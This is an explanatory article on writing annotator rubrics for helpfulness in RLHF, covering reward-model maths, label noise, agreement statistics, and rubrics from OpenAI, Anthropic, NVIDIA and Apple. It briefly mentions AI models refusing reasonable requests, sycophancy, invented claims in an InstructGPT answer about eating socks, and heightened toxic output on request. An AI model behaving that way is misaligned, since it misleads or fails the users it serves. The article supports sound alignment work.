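# Designing Annotator Rubrics for Judging Helpfulness in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

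## Helpfulness judgements and what a rubric does

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it because nobody has managed to write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The people paid or recruited to judge the responses are called annotators. They follow a rubric, a set of written instructions that covers which qualities to judge, what each rating means, and how to combine the ratings into a verdict.

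Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Their annotators got one or two sentences of description per task, but judging text takes more explanation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes current instructions as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, and most of them stay private. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to produce it, so outsiders who want to see a real rubric still turn to two OpenAI papers from 2020 and 2022.

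### One task from prompt to trained model

In an example from Zhao's (2026) lecture at Brandeis University, *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*, the prompt is to explain opportunity cost to a high school student in two or three sentences. Response A opens with a formal definition (the potential benefit someone misses by choosing one alternative over another), gives the example of studying on a Saturday when there is a concert, and closes with a sentence about resource allocation in business. Response B defines opportunity cost as what you give up when you make a choice, applies this to spending $15 on lunch, and adds that every choice has a trade-off.

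Answers A and B are both three sentences long and roughly right. Without instructions, one annotator might pick A for its fuller definition, and another might pick B because a teenager would understand it. A third might pick A because it is longer and seems to have taken more effort.

Annotators could instead work from written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, and prints part of the rubric. Under that rubric, a helpful response follows the user's intention and helps the user solve the task. Its examples of helpful behaviour include writing in clear language and not rambling. In borderline cases, annotators ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. By these criteria B probably wins, because A's last sentence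 doesn't help the student, though an annotator who cares most about the definition could still justify choosing A.

The InstructGPT annotators gave each response an overall rating from 1 to 7, answered yes/no questions about it (such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or contained violent content), and then ranked all the responses to that prompt. Each prompt had four to nine responses, so a ranking yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. Other projects show annotators two responses and ask how strongly they prefer one, on a five- or eight-point scale. Lambert notes that developers who collect these preference strengths have still reduced them to a winner and a loser for training, which discards the rubric's distinction between "slightly better" and "much better".

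The comparisons are used to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. For the opportunity cost task, the record would contain the prompt, B as the chosen response and A as the rejected one, but not the rubric or the reason B won. B's plain language, brevity or exclamation mark could each explain the choice, and only a large number of other comparisons can separate these explanations. The rubric therefore affects the reward model only through the pattern it creates in annotators' choices.

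In the last stage, the language model writes new responses and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then shifts the language model towards higher-scoring text, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this stage. A team of about 40 people produced the human data for the whole project, and their understanding of "helpful" determined how the new responses were scored.

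### What inconsistent labels do to the scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists it as the basis of the most common training objective. If the reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

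The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a wider gap gives a more confident prediction. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates who will win. Adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, because only the difference matters. The gap is the log-odds of the preference. If annotators prefer one response nine times in ten, the odds are 9 to 1 and the gap is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.20. Training minimises $-\log \text{sigmoid}(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the comparisons, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences.

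Suppose annotators now get 15% of labels backwards, at random. The true 90% preference appears in the data as 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78. The log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.27, so the reward model still learns the right winner, with a little over half the margin. The damage is uneven:

| True preference | Preference in the labels | True log-odds | Log-odds in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.28 |
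| 90% | 78% | 2.20 | 1.27 |
| 99% | 84% | 4.60 | 1.68 |

The apparent preference for one response over another cannot exceed 85%, however obvious the choice, so a far better response looks much like one that is merely better.

Experiments that deliberately corrupt labels match the arithmetic. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of several sizes on them. They report that accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the chosen response gets the higher score, holds up until 30 to 40% of labels are wrong, while the predicted probabilities move towards 50%. Some models had already lost noticeable accuracy by then, since with 30% of labels flipped they kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, depending on the dataset and the model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similarly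 slow decline when labels in the HelpSteer2 dataset are randomised. The score on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better response, was 0.804 with 25% of labels random, 0.757 with 50%, 0.722 with 75%, and 0.532, close to chance, when every label was random. More data may repair some of the loss. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that its predicted trend still held when 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels differed from their noiseless versions, though the fit was slightly looser, which the paper attributes to needing more comparisons.

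Sloppy rubrics may do more harm than these experiments suggest, mainly because the experiments use random errors, while people's errors have patterns. The experiments also measure accuracy, which depends only on which response gets the higher score. The reinforcement learning stage uses the size of the scores too, because it weighs them against the penalty for drifting from the original model.

Some of the patterns depend on the pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who mislabel more often when two responses are close in quality, as the more realistic assumption. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) works out what happens if an annotator perceives every gap as half its real size: a pair that would get the right label 90% of the time now gets it 75% of the time. Christiano and colleagues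 added a floor of carelessness, a 10% chance of a random answer, on the grounds that people slip even when the choice is obvious. And *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, are noisy, and argues that noise in preference data gathers on complex or ambiguous prompts. (Nobody holds an answer key for preferences, so the 39% is best taken as rough.)

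Error patterns that annotators share do more harm than random errors. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta simulated data with known correct labels, introduced errors into the labels, and trained a neural network on the result. When the errors were random, the network learned the true relationship despite a great deal of noise. When the simulated annotator overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and testing it against the same annotator's labels overstated its performance. The same problem would arise in RLHF if a rubric gave no guidance on length and the annotators tended to prefer longer responses. A reward model would learn that preference as readily as anything the developer wanted.

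### The parts of a rubric

A rubric has to make annotators apply the same standard, and each of its parts removes a different source of variation. A criterion names one quality to judge, such as accuracy. A level description states what a response must be like to earn a given rating on that criterion. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators rated summaries of Reddit posts for accuracy from 1 to 7. A 1 was completely wrong or made up, a 4 had at least one substantial claim that the post did not support, and a 7 had no incorrect statements or misleading implications. A summary with even a tiny unsupported detail could score no higher than 5. These rules leave it unclear what earns a 6, and the instructions referred confused annotators to a list of frequently asked questions.

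The next part of a rubric is a rule for combining criteria when they conflict. The InstructGPT rubric for final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks, except when one response was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the stakes were low. The last part is a worked example, which shows annotators a prompt and one or more responses with the intended ratings and, ideally, the reasons for them. The summary rubric included several worked examples.

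A holistic rubric asks for one overall judgement. For the opportunity cost task it might read:

> Which response would help this student more, A or B?
>
> Weigh accuracy, clarity and length together and give one answer.

An analytic rubric asks for a judgement on each criterion:

> Accuracy: 1 = wrong definition; 2 = right but incomplete; 3 = right and complete.
>
> Fit to the reader: 1 = a high school student would get lost; 2 = could follow with effort; 3 = would follow at once.

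The holistic version leaves the weighing to each annotator, so if two of them disagree, the data don't show whether they differed over the definition or over the reader. The analytic version does show this, because it scores each criterion separately. But it can also score A 3 and 2 on the two criteria and B 2 and 3. Training the reward model requires a winner, so someone still has to decide which criterion counts for more.

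Real rubrics mix the two. For comparisons, the 2020 summary rubric listed six qualities in rough order of weight, and annotators then gave a single verdict on a nine-point scale. They had no firm rule for trade-offs and were told they would learn to make them through practice and feedback. A separate task used four rated criteria with level descriptions, including overall quality.

### Measuring agreement

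The usual first check on a rubric is to have two annotators judge the same items independently and count how often they match. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of the training data agreed 77.3% of the time. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, found average agreement of 67.0% across 11 kinds of task, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3%.

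Those numbers need a baseline, because two people who toss coins also agree half the time. Take 100 pairs of responses:

| | Second annotator chose A | Second annotator chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator chose A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First annotator chose B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Raw agreement is (45 + 30) / 100 = 0.75. Cohen's kappa corrects it for luck. The first annotator chose A 60% of the time and the second 55%, so if their choices had nothing to do with each other they would both land on A in 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 of cases and both on B in 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18. Chance agreement is therefore 0.51. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the annotators actually filled:

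$$\kappa = \frac{0.75 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.49$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly all items belong to one category. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* gives an example in which 95% of items do. Chance alone then produces 90.5% agreement, so annotators who agree on 90% of items have done worse than chance. Raw agreement can easily mislead in this way on a yes/no criterion such as "contains violent content". Raw agreement is also not comparable between questions with different numbers of options, because annotators choosing at random would agree on a third of items on a three-way question and half of items on a two-way question.

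Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators and treats every mismatch as equally bad. This is too harsh for ordered ratings, where 5 versus 6 is a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 7. Weighted kappa, which AgreeStat's bibliography traces to a 1968 paper by Cohen, gives partial credit for near misses. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two annotators by calculating the proportion of possible pairs of judgements that match for each item. It suits projects where every item gets the same number of judgements. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement rather than agreement. It accepts any number of annotators, ordered scales and missing ratings, so it is the practical choice when many annotators each judge a different slice of the data.

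None of these coefficients measures how many labels are wrong. Estimating that from agreement requires an assumption. The simplest is that every pair has a right answer and each annotator misses it independently with the same probability $e$. Two annotators then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 75% agreement means $(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.75$, which gives $e \approx 0.146$. This error rate of about 15% per annotator is the same one that reduced a 90% preference to 78% above.

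The assumption often fails. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, assume instead that annotators always agree on easy items and guess at random on hard ones. Kappa then estimates the share of easy items, so the same table would mean that about half the pairs are easy and annotators guess on the rest. A majority vote among three annotators removes many of the errors if everyone slips now and then, but if all three are guessing, the result is still random.

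The 2020 summary project offers a rough test of whether annotators make independent slips or guess at random on hard items. Taking the majority of three annotators raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If annotators made independent slips, and researchers slipped as often, agreement should have risen to about 78%. If annotators purely guessed on hard items, it should not have risen at all. Slips therefore seem to explain that dataset better, or at least the subset where enough annotators had judged the same pair. But a single error rate doesn't fit the data, because the researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time.

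Both models also treat disagreement as a failure to find the right answer, but some of it comes from real differences in values, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that research on annotators has often found structure in label variation that others assumed was noise. And errors that annotators share never show up as disagreement. If both annotators wrongly prefer the longer response on ten pairs, the table records ten agreements. This is why Reidsma and Carletta reject the old rule of thumb that a kappa of 0.8 makes data safe to use, and why Artstein and Poesio warn that good agreement cannot guarantee validity, meaning that the labels measure what they are supposed to.

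## Deciding what annotators should mean by helpful

Labels are valid only relative to a standard, so a rubric's author has to choose the standard before writing any criteria. Annotators could judge by their own taste, by what they think the user wanted, or by the developer's policy. The author also has to decide what takes priority when the response that best fits the user's request is false or dangerous.

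In the opportunity cost task, the right verdict depends on whose standard the annotator applies. An annotator who studied economics may personally prefer response A but pick B when asked what a high school student would want. A developer whose policy discourages exclamation marks might want annotators to mark B down for having one.

Helpfulness can also conflict with truth. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* includes InstructGPT's answer to a question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The answer mentions experts who believe that eating a sock helps the brain leave its meditative state, then adds that no hard scientific evidence supports this. An annotator who cares most about answering the question as asked could rate this answer fairly well, while one who puts truth first would prefer a response that says there is no reason to eat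 socks.

### Two early designs

In 2022 two teams made nearly opposite choices about how to define helpfulness for annotators. At the AI developer Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked annotators to chat with a model and request help with any text-only task. At each turn the annotators chose the "more helpful and honest" of two responses and continued the conversation from there. The team mostly let annotators interpret those words for themselves.

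Bai and colleagues gave several reasons for not using a long rubric. They wanted to test training methods, not to define helpfulness. They also expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down, and a long rubric would partly replace those intuitions. Finally, they hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would give about as much value for the cost as a smaller dataset with more checking and filtering. They chose annotators by spot-checking their writing, conjecturing that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its responses well.

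The design had another advantage. The annotators wrote the prompts themselves, so they knew what they had asked for and could tell whether they had got it. Their own standard and the user's standard were therefore almost the same thing. (Almost, because someone paid to think up a task may not need the answer.)

OpenAI's InstructGPT annotators mostly judged responses to prompts that customers had written. They had to infer what each customer wanted, and they skipped prompts where the task was very unclear. The researchers acknowledged that an annotator's guess could differ from what the customer meant. They gave annotators detailed written instructions, trained them, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The prompts covered a much wider range of tasks than earlier projects on summarisation, and some touched on controversial subjects, so the team also screened applicants for sensitivity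 to the preferences of different demographic groups. The researchers said they had aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and themselves, and not to human values in general.

One check suggests that the annotators shared a standard. The team split them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the excluded group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the annotators they were trained on. But everyone in this test had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence about whether customers shared the standard.

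### Helpfulness against truth and safety

The teams also handled conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness differently. Anthropic collected data on each in separate tasks, so no annotator had to weigh one against the other. In the harm task, annotators tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and then chose the *more* harmful of two responses.

Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned only to avoid harm tended to prefer the less helpful response, and one that had learned only to be helpful tended to prefer the more harmful response. Reward models trained on a mixture learned to do both, and larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions. The developer's choice of mixture therefore took the place of a priority rule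 in the rubric. This spares annotators a hard judgement, but it leaves no written rule for which response should win in a given case. Annotators still faced one conflict, because they had to choose the more "helpful and honest" response with no instructions for cases where one response was more helpful and the other more honest.

OpenAI wrote different priority rules for different stages. When producing training data, annotators were to put helpfulness to the user first. The researchers explained that any other order would have forced difficult design decisions, which they left to future work. In the final evaluations, annotators were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, except in the low-stakes cases described earlier, because the researchers really cared about those two qualities.

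The reversal made poor results harder to interpret. Because the reward model learned one standard and annotators judged the finished language model by another, a poor result could come from bad training or from the change of rules. The team also found that when a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3, the model it was built from. This is what one would expect from training that put the user's request first, although any successful training in following instructions might have the same effect.

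A priority rule also fails if annotators can't judge the quality it puts first. Early in the project, InstructGPT's annotators had to say whether each response was potentially harmful. This required too much speculation about how customers would use the text, so the team replaced the question with ones about more concrete features.

### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Anthropic and OpenAI used different prompts, annotators and models, so we can't tell from their data what effect the instructions had. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) isolated that effect in an experiment on hate speech. They call annotation descriptive when annotators are asked for their own views, and prescriptive when they are asked to apply a standard written by the requester.

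The researchers recruited 60 adults in the UK through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The posts came from an existing collection in which three annotators had judged each post. The researchers used only posts that had split those annotators two to one, so the material was likely to provoke disagreement. The majority had labelled half of these posts hateful and the other half not hateful.

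The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and was told to ignore what other people might think. The prescriptive group judged whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, and was told to ignore personal feelings and given a link to detailed guidelines. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a short definition: a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it.

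| Group | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Based on the kappas, chance agreement was about 67% in the descriptive and control groups. The difference between the prescriptive and descriptive groups was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

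The control group is the most useful part of the experiment for anyone writing a rubric. Its members had a definition and a question about criteria, yet they agreed with each other no more than people giving their own opinions did, and the posts that divided annotators didn't differ systematically between the two groups. Röttger and colleagues conclude that annotators with little guidance tend to fall back on their own views. If a rubric's only instruction is "choose the more helpful response", annotators would probably do the same, whatever its author intended.

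The size of the effect is less likely to carry over to helpfulness. Hate speech annotators make a yes/no decision about a post of at most 140 characters, and good guidelines can settle most cases. Helpfulness annotators compare longer texts on several qualities at once, and each response can be better in some respect. InstructGPT's annotators had detailed instructions and still agreed only 73% to 77% of the time. If chance agreement on a choice between two responses is about half, that is a kappa of roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but a rubric's author shouldn't count on reaching 0.78. The experiment also tested only one set of guidelines and didn't check whether the labels matched those the guideline writers would have given.

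Prescriptive annotation has practical advantages beyond agreement. When two annotators disagree, either one of them has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and whoever wrote them can find out which and fix it. Outsiders can also read the standard and object to it. But whoever chooses the standard may ignore minority views, and annotators still have to use personal judgement in cases the guidelines don't cover.

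In descriptive annotation, a disagreement could be a real difference in belief or a mistake, and the labels alone don't show which. Representing a population also takes dozens or hundreds of annotators per item. Röttger and colleagues mention one project that collected judgements from 641 annotators, but on only 15 examples. Taking a majority vote discards the differences in belief that descriptive annotation is meant to record.

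Röttger and colleagues mainly warn against failing to choose between surveying people's beliefs and applying one belief consistently, because the resulting data does neither. Anthropic's helpfulness data arguably has this problem, since annotators followed their own ideas of helpfulness and the reward model then blended those ideas into a single score. The problem matters less for testing training methods than for building a product, because a product's developer usually wants a particular behaviour and so needs prescriptive labels.

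### Extension, evidence or authority

A developer who chooses prescriptive annotation still has to decide where the standard comes from, and how much weight annotators' judgements carry when the developer disagrees with them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that annotators can play three roles, which developers often mix up:

- *Extension*: annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider. If the designers think an annotator got a case wrong, they can simply overrule the label.
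- *Evidence*: annotators supply information that the designers lack. It may concern facts, such as whether a claim is true, or a community's preferences, such as what most people find offensive. Designers who ignore it are being irrational.
- *Authority*: annotators settle a question because they represent the public, as a small legislature would. Their verdict gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think it is mistaken.

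Each role calls for different annotators, wording and checks. The questions in this table adapt Coyne's examples to helpfulness:

| Role | Whom to recruit | What the rubric might ask | How to check the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which response better fits our policy? | Compare with the designers' answers; measure agreement |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, which response is more accurate? | Measure agreement |
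| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the population well | Which response would most students find more useful? | Don't expect agreement, or a match with the designers |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | As a representative of users, which response should the model give? | Don't expect agreement, or a match with the designers |

The roles also affect how to combine labels. If seven annotators in ten prefer a response, a developer using extension can treat the other three as noise and record a win, but a developer who wants evidence about preferences should keep the 70%, because the split is part of that evidence.

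Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, partly because OpenAI's researchers generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, and Anthropic's project as evidence, because Anthropic picked annotators for the quality of their thinking and didn't filter them by agreement.

In Coyne's view, annotators can't serve as both authority and extension, because authority depends on their independence. Training them on worked examples, or removing those who deviate, destroys that independence. Anyone who wants annotators to represent the public therefore has to give up much of what a rubric normally does.

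Extension and evidence usually conflict as well, but Coyne allows an exception that applies to helpfulness. The designers may prefer a model that serves what users want. Annotators who extend that preference have to look for evidence about users, so the developer should recruit people who understand users well. This may answer Coyne's criticism that InstructGPT's screening of applicants for their ability to identify speech that is sensitive for different groups is hard to reconcile with extension. If OpenAI's researchers wanted a model that respected those groups, the screening served their own standard.

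Coyne's criticism that InstructGPT's instructions were ambiguous is harder to answer. Annotators had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the instructions did not make clear whether to judge by company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. Coyne calls the likely result fragmentation, a dataset in which annotators have answered different questions, and suggests that it may partly explain the low agreement often found in RLHF. This is a conjecture, and Coyne asks for experiments on how much instructions change annotators' approach. The results from Röttger and colleagues' control group make the conjecture plausible, at least when instructions are as minimal as that group's.

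Coyne mainly recommends splitting the judgement into parts and choosing a role for annotators in each. Annotators would provide evidence on whether a medication dosage is correct, and apply the company's preferences on tone, a role Coyne calls extension. A representative group would decide whether the model should take a stance on a political controversy. Helpfulness also needs splitting, because it covers correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For style and helpfulness, Coyne leans towards extension because the company owns the product and has a reputation at stake. Extension also leaves the company responsible for harm, so it can't blame its annotators.

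Coyne accepts that the proposal costs more and does not settle how to weight the parts, but notes that any single overall score also weights them, whether or not anyone chose the weights. This gives rubric authors a good reason to choose the weights openly.

### OpenAI's Model Spec and Project Lily

OpenAI now publishes much of its standard for how its models should behave. The first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024) stated that researchers and annotators were meant to use it as guidelines when creating RLHF data. OpenAI hadn't yet used the draft itself, but had based parts of it on its existing RLHF documentation.

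The draft contained three kinds of principle. Objectives, such as assisting the user and benefiting humanity, gave a general direction but settled only clear-cut cases. Rules covered high-stakes matters, and neither users nor developers could override them. Defaults covered everything else and applied unless a developer or user asked for something different. When instructions conflicted, OpenAI's came first, then the application developer's, then the user's.

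One of the draft's examples shows why annotators need to know how a response will be used. The better response to a request for a short piece of code is a chatty answer with an explanation if a person will read it, but the code alone if another program will run it. An annotator who saw only the prompt and the two responses would have to guess which case applied.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also surveyed over 1,000 people around the world. It found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and it changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. In Coyne's terms, the survey looks like evidence about preferences, but it gave respondents no authority because OpenAI kept the final decision.

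News reports from September 2026 describe how annotators apply OpenAI's standard. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of people to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real conversations. According to the Italian news site Punto Informatico, an annotator on Project Lily reads the prompt and summarises in one sentence what the user is trying to achieve. The annotator then compares four responses, identifies at least three features that match or depart from the behaviour OpenAI expects, rates each response from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve), and justifies the choice in writing. Annotators look especially closely at unsourced medical, legal and financial answers.

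The expected behaviour includes a house style. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* lists sycophancy, patronising tones, emojis and "AI-speak" among the things annotators look out for. ChatGPT is allowed to write "I found some information", but not to claim personal experience, as in "as a chef, I like to...". International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* adds that OpenAI wants more restrained, professional language.

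Project Lily therefore combines the user's standard with the developer's. The one-sentence summary makes annotators commit to a reading of the prompt before they see how well the responses suit it. It should also help reviewers check whether two annotators disagreed about what the user wanted or about which response provided it. Annotators can sometimes see a summary of ChatGPT's memories of the user to help them work out what the user wanted. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this may include past uses of the chatbot and where the person might live, so the better guess comes with some loss of privacy.

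The project's annotators flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade facts. Tom's Hardware infers that other teams probably do. Coyne recommends a similar division of labour. A well-written answer with a subtle error could therefore get a 7, so some other part of the training has to penalise the error. One annotator complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. A written order of priorities would at least reduce this problem.

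OpenAI's published standard has since moved away from a uniform style. In October 2026 the company reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes this as understanding what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, rather than following instructions literally. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance, arguing that style should suit each user, as shown by that user's feedback and context. If OpenAI's rubrics change in the same way, annotators will need to judge whether a particular user would like an emoji, which is harder than applying a rule against emojis.

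The five values often conflict, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, and they don't determine how to resolve those conflicts. Thezvi adds that the hierarchy of instructions is essentially unchanged. That hierarchy determines whose instructions take priority, but a rubric also has to specify which quality does, for example when the short answer a user legitimately asked for would leave out an important caveat.

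### Questions to answer in writing

Before drafting any criteria, a rubric's author should write down answers to these questions:

1. Whose standard should annotators apply? If the answer is different for accuracy, tone and usefulness, say so for each.
2. Who is the user, and what may annotators assume about them? Say whether to skip an unclear prompt, pick the likeliest reading, or favour a response that asks for clarification.
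3. What is the order of priorities, and when can a lower one win? For a homework assistant, the answer might be: "Safety first, then accuracy, then doing what the student asked, then house style. A response with a trivial inaccuracy can still beat one that doesn't do the task."
4. Will annotators use the same order for training data and for the final evaluation? If not, why?
5. Which qualities should these annotators not judge, and who will judge them instead?
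6. When an annotator disagrees with the author about a case, does the author correct the label, reconsider the standard, or keep both views?

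## Writing the criteria and rating levels

After writing down a standard and an order of priorities, the rubric writer has to turn them into criteria and rating levels that different annotators will apply in the same way. Three companies have done this quite differently.

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), from NVIDIA, describes every level of the five criteria on which about 200 annotators rated responses. Apple's rubric is known to outsiders only through a leak. Search Engine Land's *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes the confidential 170-page document, from January 2025, that Apple used to rate digital assistants' replies. The third rubric is InstructGPT's.

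| | HelpSteer | Apple | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualities | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | Following instructions, language, concision, truthfulness, harmfulness, satisfaction | Overall quality, plus 11 yes/no items |
| Scale | 0 to 4 for each | Three points for most, four for satisfaction | 1 to 7 for overall quality |
| Comparison | None | Two responses, "same" allowed | Ranking of four to nine responses |

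### Choosing the criteria

Wang and colleagues based HelpSteer's criteria on faults they had seen while working with Open Assistant, a public dataset in which volunteers rated responses for quality, creativity and humour. Its responses were mostly helpful, but some were inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or too wordy, and the team based a criterion on each fault. They left out creativity and humour, which can get in the way when the user wants a document summarised. In Open Assistant's ratings, humour had a slightly negative correlation with quality (−0.10).

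*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) based its criteria on the reasons that people in an earlier study had given for their ratings. It removed the most subjective ones, such as ease of understanding, and added problems that matter to users, such as refusing a reasonable request. This produced ten yes/no questions about errors. Three of the errors (harmful content, bad grammar, and acting beyond a chatbot's limits) were so rare that the follow-up experiments left them out. Most of the yes/no items in the InstructGPT study also came up too rarely to show significant differences between models.

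A rating scale works poorly for a quality that rarely varies between responses, but a checkbox can still be useful. A developer may want to catch every violent response, even if only one response in a thousand is violent, and ticking a box takes little time.

InstructGPT's items also show that a question is easier to answer when the answer is visible in the response. Four items are about the task: whether the response failed to follow the instruction, satisfied any constraint in it, made up facts, or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. The other seven cover sexual content, violent content, encouragement of violence or self-harm, denigration of a protected class, harmful advice, opinions and moral judgements. An annotator can find violent content by reading the response, but judging whether it "gives harmful advice" still takes some of the guesswork that made the team drop "potentially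 harmful". A "yes" is good for the constraint item but bad for most of the others, so a tired annotator could easily tick the wrong box.

### Separating criteria that overlap

To test whether two criteria are distinct, rubric designers can imagine a response that does well on one and badly on the other, then check whether an annotator following the written definitions would rate it that way. HelpSteer's criteria often fail this test. The last column gives each criterion's correlation with the helpfulness rating.

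| Criterion | What it covers | A rating of 0 | A rating of 4 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Overall usefulness | Misses what the user wanted | Fits the spirit of the request completely | |
| Correctness | No mistakes or invented facts; covers everything required | All wrong, or irrelevant | All right, with nothing necessary missing | 0.85 |
| Coherence | Clear, self-consistent, not repetitive | Incomprehensible | Perfectly clear | 0.63 |
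| Complexity | Difficulty of the language | A child could follow it | An expert could have written it | 0.24 |
| Verbosity | Length and detail, given the request | As short as possible | Particularly long or wordy | 0.26 |

"Correctness" combines accuracy with completeness. A response can be accurate but leave out half of what the user asked for, or cover everything but get some of it wrong. Correctness also includes relevance, since a true response to a different question gets a 0.

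The definition of "coherence" includes avoiding repetition, but repetition also makes a response verbose. Worse, none of the five level descriptions for coherence mention repetition. A clear, consistent response that makes its main point twice would therefore earn a 4 under the level descriptions, even though it has a fault under the definition.

Correctness also overlaps with helpfulness. A response at level 2 for correctness is "more or less aligned with what the prompt asks for", and a response at level 4 for helpfulness is completely aligned with it. An annotator who follows these definitions will therefore give similar ratings for both.

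Complexity and verbosity have a different problem. They describe a response without judging it, so a higher rating doesn't mean a better response. Such labels are legitimate, and NVIDIA wanted them so that users could ask for simpler or longer answers. But a rubric for choosing the better response would need to measure whether the length or language suits the user, as Apple's concision scale does for length. On that scale, a response is "good" if it is focused and meets expectations for length, and "bad" if it is far too wordy or too short to help.

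### Describing levels by what annotators can see

HelpSteer's level descriptions for correctness are, in shortened form:

- 4: completely correct, with no necessary details missing and nothing false or misleading
- 3: mostly accurate, with a small amount missing but nothing misleading or invented
- 2: a mix of correct and incorrect, perhaps with missing details or minor inventions
- 1: some correct elements, but mostly wrong or incomplete
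- 0: completely incorrect, or irrelevant to the prompt

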